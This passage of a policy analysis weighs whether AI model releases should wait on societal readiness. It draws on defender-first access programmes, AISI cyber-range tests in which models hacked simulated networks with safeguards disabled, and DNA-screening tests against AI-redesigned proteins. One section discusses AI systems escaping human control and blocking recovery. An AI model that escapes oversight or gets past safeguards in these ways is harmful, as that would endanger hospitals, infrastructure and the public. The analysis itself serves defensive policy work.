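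Earlier warning can give defenders more time to prepare. If developers report the computing power they plan to use and register large training runs, governments can start assessing a new capability before it exists. Bernardi and colleagues note that two US research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, invested in hardening infrastructure before AI tools for finding software flaws had spread. Installing defences is harder to speed up, because it depends on many organisations understanding what to do, having the staff and money, and sometimes coordinating across borders. A late defence may also leave permanent damage, because some harms, such as political instability after mass unemployment, are much harder to reverse than to prevent.

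Software security is the most hopeful case. Defenders have long had automated tools that find flaws on a scale no person can match, including fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of unusual inputs until one makes it fail. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two Princeton computer scientists, write in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that attackers could download these tools freely, but defenders had better access to the systems they were testing and gained more. They admit that earlier transitions were painful. In the early days of internet worms, fifteen-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines.

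Whether defenders can finish in time therefore depends on the threat and on the organisation facing it. A browser maker may be able to send a fix to most users within days. Kapoor and Narayanan expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be at real risk, and *D* is likely to be longest there. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on open-weight models, argues that societies have only a short time to prepare while the threats are still comparatively limited.

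### Whether anyone will use the delay

A gate can lengthen the defence lead time by making the problem seem less urgent. If a six-month gate leads defenders to start six months later, *D* rises from 14 to 20 months and they are exposed for six months, the same as without the gate.

Governments have good reasons to put off building resilience. Kapoor and Narayanan explain that it requires legislation, funding, cooperation between agencies and help for the many organisations that must strengthen their own defences. The US government struggles with all of these. Restricting an AI company is easier, since the president can sometimes do it alone and the company bears most of the burden.

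A readiness criterion is meant to change these incentives. As with staged release, a company that can't release its model until the criterion is met has a commercial reason to help meet it, though it may find it cheaper to lobby for a lower standard. Commey suggests tying a period of defender-first access to concrete milestones, such as tested patches, protected assets and help for organisations that could not install a defence on their own.

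His model shows why the milestones matter more than the length of the period. Defenders get a head start only if they deploy their protection before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy at a rate of *μ* per year, attackers find substitutes at a rate of *λ*, and the period lasts *τ* years, the probability of a head start is

*μ* / (*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − e<sup>−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*</sup>)

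Suppose that defenders take two years on average (*μ* = 0.5) and attackers three months (*λ* = 4). A one-year period would then succeed 11% of the time. Extending it to two years barely helps, since even an unlimited period would succeed only one time in nine. If defenders worked twice as fast, a one-year period would succeed about 20% of the time. At Commey's baseline rates, where defenders with early access take about five months and attackers a little over a year, a one-year period would succeed about 70% of the time. All of these rates are assumptions. Nobody has measured how long defenders take to turn access to a model into working protection.

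Some people doubt that anyone will prepare for a threat before it has been demonstrated, and recent events lend them some support. Axios reports that OpenAI's July incident was the first security breach that Altman had felt "viscerally", and he spoke about giving society time to harden only afterwards. Lambert thinks that Black October brought more people and resources into repairing software. The 2025 essay on open-weight models goes further and argues that releasing such models probably does more good than harm at the level where they can help amateurs with biological weapons, partly because the releases make society more aware of AI and help outside safety researchers. Its author nevertheless declines to campaign for the releases, given how many people they might kill and how uncertain the benefit is.

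A demonstration doesn't require a public release, though. An unreleased model carried out most of the break-in that alarmed Altman. Developers could show officials what an unreleased model can do in a controlled test against a copy of a real system.

Governments can also prepare without knowing which threat will come. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) criticises the usual method of ranking threats by likelihood and impact and planning for the highest-ranked ones. Experts disagree too much about AI for such a ranking to be reliable. The alternative is to identify abilities that would be useful in many possible futures, and to settle in advance who will act and with what authority, resources and expertise. Britain already supplements its ranking of national risks with an assessment of the government's ability to respond. A hospital that can run for a week without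 its network is better prepared for a criminal gang, an escaped model or a flood, and its managers can start working towards this before any of those threats has been demonstrated.

### Defenders need the stronger models

Holding back a model can deprive defenders of their best tool. OpenAI describes *GPT‑6 Cyber*, which it introduced in November 2026, as a major advance in finding and fixing vulnerabilities. If a readiness requirement had kept it from everyone, the people repairing software would have had to use something weaker.

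Hugging Face ran into a version of this problem during the July break-in. Commey recounts how its staff tried to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. They first tried commercial models, which refused because their safeguards treated the real attack code in the records as an attack. The staff finished the work with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model running on their own machines. Hugging Face later recommended keeping safeguards on commercial models and having a vetted open model in reserve.

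Supporters of a gate can answer that it need not apply to defenders. In the earlier example, if vetted defenders get the model at once and everyone else waits, *D* returns to 14 and the exposure returns to zero. Deciding whom to vet is difficult, though. A list of large software companies leaves out the volunteer who maintains a small program that thousands of hospitals rely on. Commey finds that a selected group can substitute for broad access only if it covers about the same systems as the wider community and installs protection about as quickly.

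He also compared four release policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Releasing the weights with safeguards was best in 44% of them, giving defenders access before release in 31%, keeping the model under the developer's control in 18%, and releasing it with minimal restrictions in 7%. These percentages are shares of the combinations he tested, not probabilities that each policy is right. The share for developer control rose to 32% when Commey widened the ranges of his assumptions and fell to 8% when he narrowed them. The best policy therefore depends heavily on quantities that nobody has measured, including how quickly attackers find substitutes.

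### Rivals may continue

Even a well-designed gate fails if attackers can get the capability from a developer who ignores it. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its weights eleven days later, and an American gate would not have stopped it. The Internet Governance Project, a research group that opposes a pause, argues that the major powers would not trust one another to stop or let rivals inspect their most advanced systems, and that even if they could detect cheating, they could not enforce an agreement to pause against a large state. The headline of the Axios report calls the situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which each lab does better by continuing, whatever the others do, though all might prefer to slow down together.

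This objection is strongest when the rival is close behind. UK AISI and CAISI found Kimi K3 well below the leading American models. On a test of 41 flaws in the software Chrome uses to run web pages, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the program, while the most capable models did so in 20 cases on average. A gate on the leading developers would still have delayed the abilities only their models had. It could also slow rivals who train their models on the leaders' outputs, a practice called distillation. If a gate on the leaders delays the rival by three months instead of six, attackers get the capability at month 11, and people are exposed for three months instead of six.

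Falling behind may also harm a country less than it expects. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, that resilience is itself a national advantage. The pentathlon consists of five contests: developing general AI, adopting it in the economy, dominating the global market for it, using it for military power, and avoiding a large-scale disaster. Jackson compares getting advanced AI first to winning a sprint, after which a marathon begins. Countries gain benefits from AI year after year, but they also suffer accidents, misuse and disruption, and the winner is the country that accumulates the most after subtracting these losses. Jackson found that the American and Chinese AI strategies include measures to manage risk but don't treat the ability to manage it as a source of national advantage.

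He illustrates the idea with a runner-up that starts later than the leader but has 5% lower costs. Whether and when the runner-up overtakes the leader depends on how large the costs are. To use invented numbers, suppose that AI brings each country benefits of 100 a year and that the leader's costs are 90, for a net gain of 10 a year. The runner-up's costs are then 85.5 and its net gain is 14.5, so if it starts three years late, its total net gain overtakes the leader's about 9.7 years after the leader started. If the leader's costs were only 20, the yearly net gains would be 80 and 81, and overtaking would take 243 years. If the leader's costs were 102, it would lose 2 a year while the runner-up gained 3.1.

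A six-month delay is much easier to recover from. With costs of 90, a country that waited six months and reduced its costs by 5% as a result would catch up in about 19 months. This calculation leaves out any lasting power the leader gains by being first, such as a military advantage, and it assumes that costs and benefits never change. Jackson argues for investing in resilience, not for delaying models. His paper weakens the claim that a cautious country must lose, but only if accidents and misuse are expensive and the country uses the delay to reduce them.

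### Building resilience without restricting models

Kapoor and Narayanan accept that AI creates real risks of misuse and want much more investment in resilience, but they object to making resilience a condition for releasing models. They argue that preventing the spread of dangerous AI relies on a single chokepoint, whereas resilience distributes defences across society. They would rather pay security experts to find flaws, use AI to test the defences of schools and power grids, and screen orders for synthetic DNA more carefully. These measures help whether or not an attacker uses AI.

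They set a high bar for what they call extraordinary interventions. A measure is more extraordinary the more it restricts people because of harms that have not occurred, the more it burdens companies for what criminals might do with their products, and the more it bypasses ordinary lawmaking. A readiness criterion does the first two almost by design, though a legislature could avoid the third by writing the criterion into law.

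These critics also doubt that such measures would stay limited. Governments can control nuclear weapons partly because enriched uranium is hard to obtain, but AI has no equivalent bottleneck. To keep a capability scarce, governments would have to restrict open models, then access to commercial ones, and perhaps eventually what researchers may publish. The critics cite the US government's past attempt to restrict encryption software, which later became the basis of online banking and shopping.

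Supporters of readiness criteria can agree with most of this, but they disagree with Kapoor and Narayanan about how much a short delay is worth. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that restrictions can provide a delay of a few months at most, and conclude that governments should put resilience first. They accept that testing models before release could, if done well, give defenders more time. In the earlier example, a three-month delay would halve the period of exposure. If hospitals need that time, a few months could justify a gate that expires, though not a permanent licensing system.

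It remains unclear whether society would build resilience without a readiness criterion. Kapoor and Narayanan's own account of government is discouraging, and they expect policymakers who neglect resilience to end up taking more onerous and less effective measures. A criterion might create the pressure to build it. But a government too weak to fund better hospital security may also be too weak to inspect it honestly, in which case more powerful models would either remain blocked or be permitted for the wrong reasons.

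### Criteria that are never met

A readiness criterion without an end date could become a permanent ban. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany adopted a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy that became part of a plan to abandon nuclear power. Other moratoriums have ended quickly, including the one scientists declared on recombinant DNA research in 1974. A readiness criterion seems especially likely to last because the standard has to rise as models improve. Delay also has drawbacks. Bernardi and colleagues point out that restricting what a model can do with virology may hinder the scientists who fight disease as well as the terrorists who would spread it.

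How fast the standard rises depends on how it is written. The hospital criterion leaves each hospital exposed for two days. If the attack took half a day to develop instead of one day, hospitals would have to update within two and a half days to keep the same exposure. However fast the attack became, the requirement would never fall below two days, so a country whose hospitals updated that quickly would continue to pass. This holds only while models improve in speed alone, because a model that could break into fully updated hospitals would require a different defence.

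Regulators can make a permanent halt less likely by choosing a standard that some countries already meet and by setting a deadline for each decision. They could also permit a model unless an inspection finds a specified failure. That would protect developers from a slow regulator, but it could leave the public relying on an unprepared hospital that nobody had inspected.

The opposite danger is that capabilities jump suddenly when the gate opens. If the gate applies only to release, developers can keep improving their models while they wait. Suppose a company would normally release a better model every two months and a gate holds it back for a year. When the gate opens, the public and attackers could get six steps of progress at once. A halt to training could have a similar effect, because chips and methods would keep improving and developers could use all the improvements as soon as the halt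 ended. Releasing the intermediate models one at a time would give defenders a chance to adjust to each, provided each release had to meet the criterion for its own capabilities.

### Systems beyond human control

The hospital criterion assumes that people can still install patches and restore backups. An AI system that had escaped human control might prevent both. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) argues that the capabilities that make loss of control possible also erode society's existing resilience. It describes a "state of vulnerability", in which a system has, or could acquire, enough capability, resources and permissions to cause a loss of control once something triggers it. People can create this state by giving an advanced system wide powers in a high-stakes setting, or a sufficiently advanced system could create it on its own.

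Adaptation can help more in the first case. Bernardi and colleagues consider a gradual loss of control in which companies, governments and armies hand over decisions because AI seems more efficient. They suggest limiting automation in high-stakes fields, requiring human approval for some decisions, protecting whistleblowers and removing harmful AI systems from decision-making roles. A readiness criterion could require such rules before a model is given more authority, but the rules would work only while people could still enforce them.

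If a system can defeat any attempt to enforce rules on it, the defenders' lead time (*D* in the formula) is infinite, and no delay is long enough to bring the exposure to zero. A delay could still help if researchers used it to make the next model controllable, but better-prepared hospitals would not show that they had succeeded. *Beyond the Binary* argues that preparing society must reinforce, not replace, the governance of AI models. For loss of control, the decision to escalate has to depend on model-side criteria, even if a country's defences have passed every inspection.

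## Readiness against AI-enabled cyberattacks

A country is ready for a model that excels at hacking if five kinds of work happen quickly enough. Researchers must find the serious flaws in important software, its makers must fix them, and the hospitals, banks and water companies that use it must install the fixes. Some attacks will still succeed, so these organisations must also detect intruders and restore service.

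Finding software flaws faster protects people only after someone installs the fixes. Suppose AI finds 1,000 serious flaws a month, software makers can fix 200, and hospitals can install 150 of the fixes. If AI found 2,000 instead, hospitals would still install 150 fixes a month, but the backlog of known, unfixed flaws would grow by 1,800 a month instead of 800. The backlog is dangerous because attackers with a similar model can find the same flaws, and someone could leak the reports. A published patch also helps attackers a little by showing roughly where the flaw was, so hospitals that install it late are worse off until they do.

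Software that nobody uses yet is an exception. If its makers find a flaw before release, no customer has to install anything.

### How quickly attackers and defenders move

Attackers were already faster than many defenders before the current models. Google's security firm Mandiant estimated in *How Low Can You Go?* (2024) that in 2023 attackers took five days on average to exploit a flaw once its patch was available, down from 63 days in 2018 and 2019. Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organisations fully repaired only about 54% of flaws in firewalls and other devices at the edge of their networks during the year, and that the median repair took 32 days.

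If attacks began on day 5 and an organisation installed the patch on day 32, it would be exposed for 27 days. If its daily chance of a break-in were 1%, as in the earlier hospital example, its risk would be about 24% per flaw. The real average is probably lower, since Mandiant counted only flaws that attackers exploited, and most flaws are never exploited.

AI has since led software makers to fix many more flaws. The head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said in November 2026 that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in single updates, and that the Linux kernel project had fixed more than 1,000 in a month. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.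 *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) adds that none of the weaknesses involved were new. Attackers were combining existing hacking software with cheap open models to exploit familiar mistakes faster.

KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the NCSC now wants organisations to connect fewer systems to the internet and to install patches within hours. Many organisations would struggle to do this even with excellent tools. Cisco asked 8,000 security practitioners what would have helped most in their last incident, and six in ten named fixing an organisational problem, such as disconnected teams or missing skills (*Relentless Defense*, 2026). Cisco sells security products, so it had little commercial reason to play down technical problems.

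### Giving Claude Mythos Preview to defenders first

The largest trial of defender-first access so far began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced that it would withhold Claude Mythos Preview from the public and give it to selected defenders. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to groups that support open-source software.

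By 22 May, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws rated high or critical in severity. Some partners fixed their own code quickly. Mozilla repaired 271 flaws in a single version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. Anthropic gave no total for the partners' repairs but published figures for its own scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects.

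| Open-source flaws by 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Serious, by the model's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Of these, checked by people | 1,752 |
| Found to be real | 1,587 |
| Found to be real and serious | 1,094 |
| Serious flaws reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Reported serious flaws patched | 75 |

Maintainers had patched 14% of the flaws in the 530 reports, some of which went straight to them without a human check. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write fixes. Anthropic expected many more patches, since most maintainers were still early in the 90 days they customarily get before a finder publishes a flaw. It put the average repair time at two weeks, but if that average covers only finished repairs, it leaves out the flaws that were taking longest to fix.

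On 9 June, 18 days after that count, Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use, with the same underlying model as the new version of Mythos. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Fable 5 passes risky requests about cybersecurity and some other subjects to a weaker model. Earlier that month, Anthropic had written in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer yet had strong enough safeguards for such a release. At the launch, it described its safeguards as "now robust enough for a general release". Anthropic had therefore tied the release to a model-side criterion, and leaving all 530 flaws unpatched would not have delayed it.

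A developer can defend that choice because, if the safeguards work, the public gets a useful model without its hacking ability, and hospitals are no more exposed than before. Anthropic later tested 50 hacking tasks on another model, Opus 5.5, and the safeguards blocked every one at the first prompt for users without special access. In the same test, the safeguards still blocked 46 tasks for verified users in the "Defense" tier, which is for work such as incident response, but blocked none for those in the "Red Team" tier, which is for authorised attack testing, who completed 34, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026).

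However, one developer's safeguards don't restrain another developer's model. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached a similar level of hacking ability within about two months of the April announcement. By autumn, the open-weight GLM-5.3 was comparable too. Defenders outside the first group had little time to catch up.

None of the eleven named partners runs a hospital or a water system. Hospitals and water systems benefit when Microsoft or Apple patches software they use, but they still have to install the patch, and they may rely on specialised programs that no partner examined. Anthropic acknowledged that millions of organisations and developers were vulnerable. It planned to add more infrastructure providers and open-source maintainers, and to shift its support from finding flaws towards fixing them and installing the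 patches.

### What the numbers since then show

Discovery of software flaws still outpaces repair. The Hacker News reports that Anthropic counted at least 129,000 verified flaws found through Project Glasswing between April and July, plus 5,500 from open-source scanning up to October. The company rated more than 33,000 of these as serious. It based the count on a survey of some partners and expects the true impact to be at least five times higher.

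The security company VulnCheck is much less impressed in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), where Patrick Garrity examines Anthropic's public ledger of open-source flaws. On 2 November, the ledger listed 37,966 findings and 217 fixes. Over the previous eight weeks, Anthropic had added 11,813 findings and only 15 fixes.

These figures exaggerate the gap. The ledger leaves out the partners' repairs to their own software, and Anthropic updates it only occasionally. Garrity traced 442 published vulnerability records to Anthropic, about twice the number of fixes in the ledger. But even if the true number of fixes were ten times the ledger's count, most of the findings would remain unrepaired.

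Some of the findings may not need repair. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had received 34 published reports. They decided 19 were not security flaws, rated six as low in severity and were still assessing nine. Anthropic says 94.2% of its checked findings are real. Although curl is only one project, the disagreement matters for a readiness criterion because the number of repairs required depends on who decides which flaws are serious.

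The ledger also marks more than 1,600 findings as duplicates, up from two in September. A jump that large may partly reflect a change in record-keeping. Garrity attributes the duplicates to reports waiting so long that other people find and fix the flaws first. If so, attackers can find those flaws too, and keeping a flaw secret protects users for only a limited time.

Early access clearly helped defenders find flaws, and it helped organisations with their own engineers fix them. Nobody yet knows how many attacks it prevented. Attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published flaws by November. Perhaps defenders fixed the others in time, attackers never noticed them, or the flaws were of little use for real attacks. Garrity favours the last explanation and suspects that Anthropic's warnings were partly marketing.

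To test the effect of early access fairly, Anthropic could have randomly chosen half of a set of comparable open-source projects to scan in April, scanned the rest in July, and counted successful attacks on each group. Comparing the April partners with other organizations is a poor substitute because most partners were large companies that were probably better defended from the start. Even a random trial would need a very large sample. If attackers exploited two of 442 flaws in one group and four of 442 in the other, chance could easily explain the difference. Researchers would learn more from measuring how soon users in each group installed the fixes, because installations are far more common than attacks.

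### What the cyber ranges leave out

AISI tests how well models can carry out cyberattacks by having them try to break into simulated networks, called cyber ranges, without human help. The table shows how quickly models improved over eight months.

| Results published | Model | Range | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
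| May 2026 | Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

The Last Ones is the 32-step company network that Kimi K3 later solved once in ten attempts. The AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the testers could not tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended network, because the test network had no active defenders. They later reached much the same conclusion about Kimi K3. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports the results for the newer version of Mythos Preview and describes Cooling Tower as a simulated industrial control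 system.

Zero Energy was meant to be much harder. AISI spent five months building it, with advice from the NCSC, and gave it stronger security controls. AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the builders left no deliberate way in, unlike in The Last Ones. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its ranges before.

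Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Twelve successes in twelve attempts are strong evidence of a high success rate on this particular network, since a model that succeeded only 78% of the time would match that result about 5% of the time.

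The conditions still favoured the attacker. AISI switched off the models' safeguards, so the result shows what someone who stole the weights or got past the safeguards might do, but is little evidence of what ordinary customers could do. A configuration error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though it did not give them any passwords. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that automated controls were running but no security team was watching or responding. The network was also smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, so there were fewer ways in but also less to search.

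A security team might have changed the result. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, so staff who noticed the intrusion at once and isolated the affected machines within five hours could have interrupted all twelve runs. But they might not have noticed it until the end, and a model trying to avoid detection might have worked more quietly. AISI has not tested either possibility on Zero Energy. It calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling" for what the models can do.

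In exercises by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, testers gained control across the networks of two critical infrastructure organisations. Only one organisation's security team detected and contained the first intrusion, according to The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026). Two organisations are too few to estimate a national rate, but the exercises suggest that a test range without defenders may be realistic for some targets.

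Other tests show that models still have limits. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular reports giving the model challenges on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any of the "Elite" ones.

Regulators shouldn't rely on those limits for long. In February, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can complete reliably had been doubling every 4.7 months (Help Net Security, *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*). Its estimate the previous November was eight months. Task length would grow 2.8-fold in a year at the slower rate and 5.9-fold at the faster one. A country that passed an annual inspection would face much stronger attackers before the next one.

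### Defences that take decades

Some defences take far longer to install than a software patch. Banks, messaging services and software makers rely on public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate securely and prove who they are. A large enough quantum computer could break the methods most of them use. The US standards agency, NIST, asked for quantum-resistant replacements in 2016 and published its first three finished standards in August 2024. In a draft plan that November, it proposed to disallow the vulnerable methods after 2035. In March 2025, the NCSC asked British organisations to find every system that needs changing by 2028, complete the most urgent changes by 2031 and finish by 2035. The defence lead time is 19 years, measured from NIST's first request to the final deadline.

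Progress toward quantum-resistant cryptography is uneven. The internet company Cloudflare reported in October 2025 that most of the human web traffic it handled used quantum-resistant encryption. Browser makers and large web services had achieved this with updates that users barely noticed. But work to replace existing digital signatures, which prove that a website or software update is genuine, with quantum-resistant ones had hardly begun.

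Even a finished migration cannot protect everything, because attackers can copy encrypted data now and decrypt it once they have a quantum computer. If a hospital sends a patient's record with a vulnerable encryption method in 2034 and the record must stay private for 20 years, that method has to remain unbroken until 2054.

Researchers are now using AI to test the replacements. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published on 28 July 2026, describes how Mythos Preview and one researcher found an attack on HAWK, a candidate US standard for quantum-resistant signatures. The work took 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs, after experts had reviewed HAWK for two years. The attack effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. Cryptographers measure strength in bits, and each extra bit doubles an attacker's work, so halving a strength of 128 bits would make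 an attack about 18 billion billion times easier. HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after publication. Nobody had deployed it, so no one had to replace it.

On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers by an internal model on lattice problems, the mathematical problems behind several of the new standards. One describes a quantum algorithm that solves certain structured lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, meaning that the work required grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size but much more slowly than exponentially. The other three papers support the security of some lattice systems. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, found in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, two of NIST's finished standards. The panel expects the attack to improve but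 advises organisations to continue migrating. NIST said on 3 December that it remained confident in its standards.

That same week, US officials urged a faster switch because of separate, unpublished discoveries about cryptography already in use, though they saw no "immediate and widespread threat" (The Record, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*, 2026). These discoveries are a reason to replace old methods sooner, but the AI results (HAWK and the lattice attack) show that a replacement may also need replacing.

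A gate that required a finished migration could block stronger models until 2035, long after rivals had caught up. A rule that applied only to public release would not have covered the lattice attack, because an internal model found it. A rule that banned all use of such models would also have delayed the three papers that support the new systems.

### Possible cyber criteria

The consulting firm Booz Allen, which sells cybersecurity services to governments, wants to put critical infrastructure on a "binding readiness clock". *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), its report making this proposal, does not suggest that AI developers should wait for the infrastructure to be ready. Under a readiness gate, developers could not release a stronger model if the infrastructure missed its deadline. Regulators could base the gate on installed fixes, live exercises or the ability to replace encryption.

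The rule described earlier would keep a model with defenders until software makers had repaired 95% of the serious flaws it found. Regulators could also require that the repairs be installed at 95% of a random sample of hospitals and water companies. The developer would report the flaws to a public agency, and inspectors would check the installations. For the open-source flaws of May 2026, the repair rule would have required 504 repairs out of 530, which is 429 more than maintainers had made. A developer could pass more easily by looking for fewer flaws or reporting only those that are easy to fix, so the agency would need to run its own searches. It would also need to settle disputes like the one over curl. Some old medical equipment can't take updates, so the rule would have to accept other protection for it, such as disconnecting it from the internet.

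Live exercises would test detection and recovery. A government team would use the new model, with its safeguards off, to attack copies of real hospital networks. Each hospital's usual security staff would defend its copy without knowing the date in advance. A hospital would pass if its staff contained the attack before it reached patient records or emergency systems and could then rebuild the network from backups within two days. As with the inspections described earlier, a small sample could mislead. If attackers would succeed against 10% of hospitals, inspectors would need to test 29 for the chance that all of them pass to fall below 5%.

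These exercises are expensive, and hospitals that pass them individually may not cope with a wave of attacks. Many organisations rely on the same outside specialists after a break-in, and *Agentic attacks, critical flaws fuel demand for incident response* (Jones, 2026) reports that demand for them is already rising. A national exercise would have to attack many hospitals at once to find out whether there are enough specialists.

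Regulators could test how quickly essential services can change encryption methods. Each service would keep a complete list of its systems that use public-key cryptography, and inspectors would time its staff as they replaced one method with another on a test network. A 30-day limit, for instance, would be achievable long before 2035 and would remain useful if someone broke one of the new standards. But quick replacement cannot protect data that attackers have already copied, and it would not prevent the familiar mistakes behind the attacks that the NCSC reported in November.

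## Readiness against AI-enabled biological attacks

An AI model can carry out a cyberattack by itself, but a biological attack also requires someone to obtain materials and succeed in the laboratory. These physical steps give defenders chances to intervene that they don't have with software. If they miss those chances, the damage can be much harder to contain than after a cyberattack, because a pathogen spreads from person to person and a vaccine has to be tested, manufactured and administered before it protects anyone.

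The earliest chance to stop a biological attack is when someone orders synthetic DNA. If an outbreak follows, health services can try to detect it quickly, masks and clean air can slow it, and vaccines and treatments can eventually end it.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Researchers buy custom-made DNA from commercial suppliers, who can screen each order for dangerous sequences and check that the customer is legitimate. In *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a strategy published by the US think tank IFP, staff of the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio argue that this screening is the best place to stop an attack. They compared it with more than 200 other points of intervention, from pipettes to the ventilated cabinets in which scientists handle microbes. None looked as promising, because almost every way of engineering a pandemic pathogen requires synthetic DNA, and because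 suppliers can tell from an order what the customer wants to make.

IFP counts roughly 200 suppliers of gene-length DNA, with 33% in China, 25% in the United States and 11% in the European Union. *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Zakaria, Peresson et al., 2026) uses a wider count of more than 700 suppliers and reports that only a small fraction have screening that outsiders can identify. Others may screen without advertising it, but researchers posing as attackers found in several tests that a determined buyer could obtain hazardous sequences.

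The strategy aims for more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and for 90% to correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If an attacker then picked a supplier at random, with an 80% chance that it screens and a 90% chance that its screening works, the supplier would stop the order 72% of the time. An attacker who tried three times would succeed at least once 63% of the time, so suppliers also need to report the orders they refuse. If investigators had a 90% chance of catching the attacker after each refusal, the attacker's chance of ever succeeding would stay at about 30%, however many times they were willing to try.

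Sentinel Bio's staff compare screening by suppliers with LoJack, a hidden transmitter that helped police trace stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in American cities that adopted LoJack, even though fewer than 2% of cars had it, because thieves couldn't tell which cars to avoid. The comparison is a little too encouraging, because in their own model low coverage achieves almost nothing, and security starts to improve quickly only once 50–60% of suppliers screen.

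Secrecy about which suppliers screen orders also complicates a readiness criterion. If inspectors published the names of suppliers that failed, attackers would know where to buy. Inspectors could publish only the national pass rate, but outsiders would then find it harder to check the inspectors' work.

Cost is becoming less of an obstacle to screening DNA synthesis customers. According to a study that IFP cites, checking a customer costs $1.18 with the help of AI, compared with $14.04 for a human reviewer. However, the field is short of people. Fewer than 50 people worldwide work full-time on securing DNA synthesis, and none of them works full-time on benchtop synthesizers, which let laboratories make their own DNA.

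### Testing the software against AI-redesigned proteins

Screening software has traditionally looked for sequences that resemble known dangerous ones. AI design tools can rewrite a protein with a quite different sequence, and the new version may still work the same way. In a study published in *Science* in October 2025, Microsoft researchers and their partners tested whether such proteins could get past the software.

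Researchers used AI to create altered versions of proteins of concern and ran the sequences through the tools that screen DNA synthesis orders. *The Paraphrase Project*, a summary by the senior author, Eric Horvitz, describes how they then worked with four DNA synthesis companies to patch the tools. Some of the tools could not reliably detect the redesigned sequences before the patches. Afterwards, the tools detected an average of 97% of the versions most likely to have kept their original function, according to *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, an earlier report on the same project by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues.

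The 97% average could include one much weaker tool. If three of the four tools each caught 99% of the sequences, the fourth would have caught only 91%. The researchers also relied only on computer predictions to judge which proteins would probably still work, so nobody knows how many of the missed 3% were dangerous, or whether some of the versions they excluded were dangerous too.

Still, the study is a rare example of defenders finding a weakness caused by AI and repairing it before any known attack. Microsoft first reported the problem in October 2023, so the defence lead time was at most about two years. The repair may not last that long. Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) warn in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that AI agents may already have made many screening systems inadequate unless they are patched further. They add that checking only gene-length orders is no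 longer enough, because laboratories have become better at assembling DNA from short pieces. All three work at Sentinel Bio, and they say they would give screening a lower priority if it stopped working well enough.

### Screening law in the United States, Europe and China

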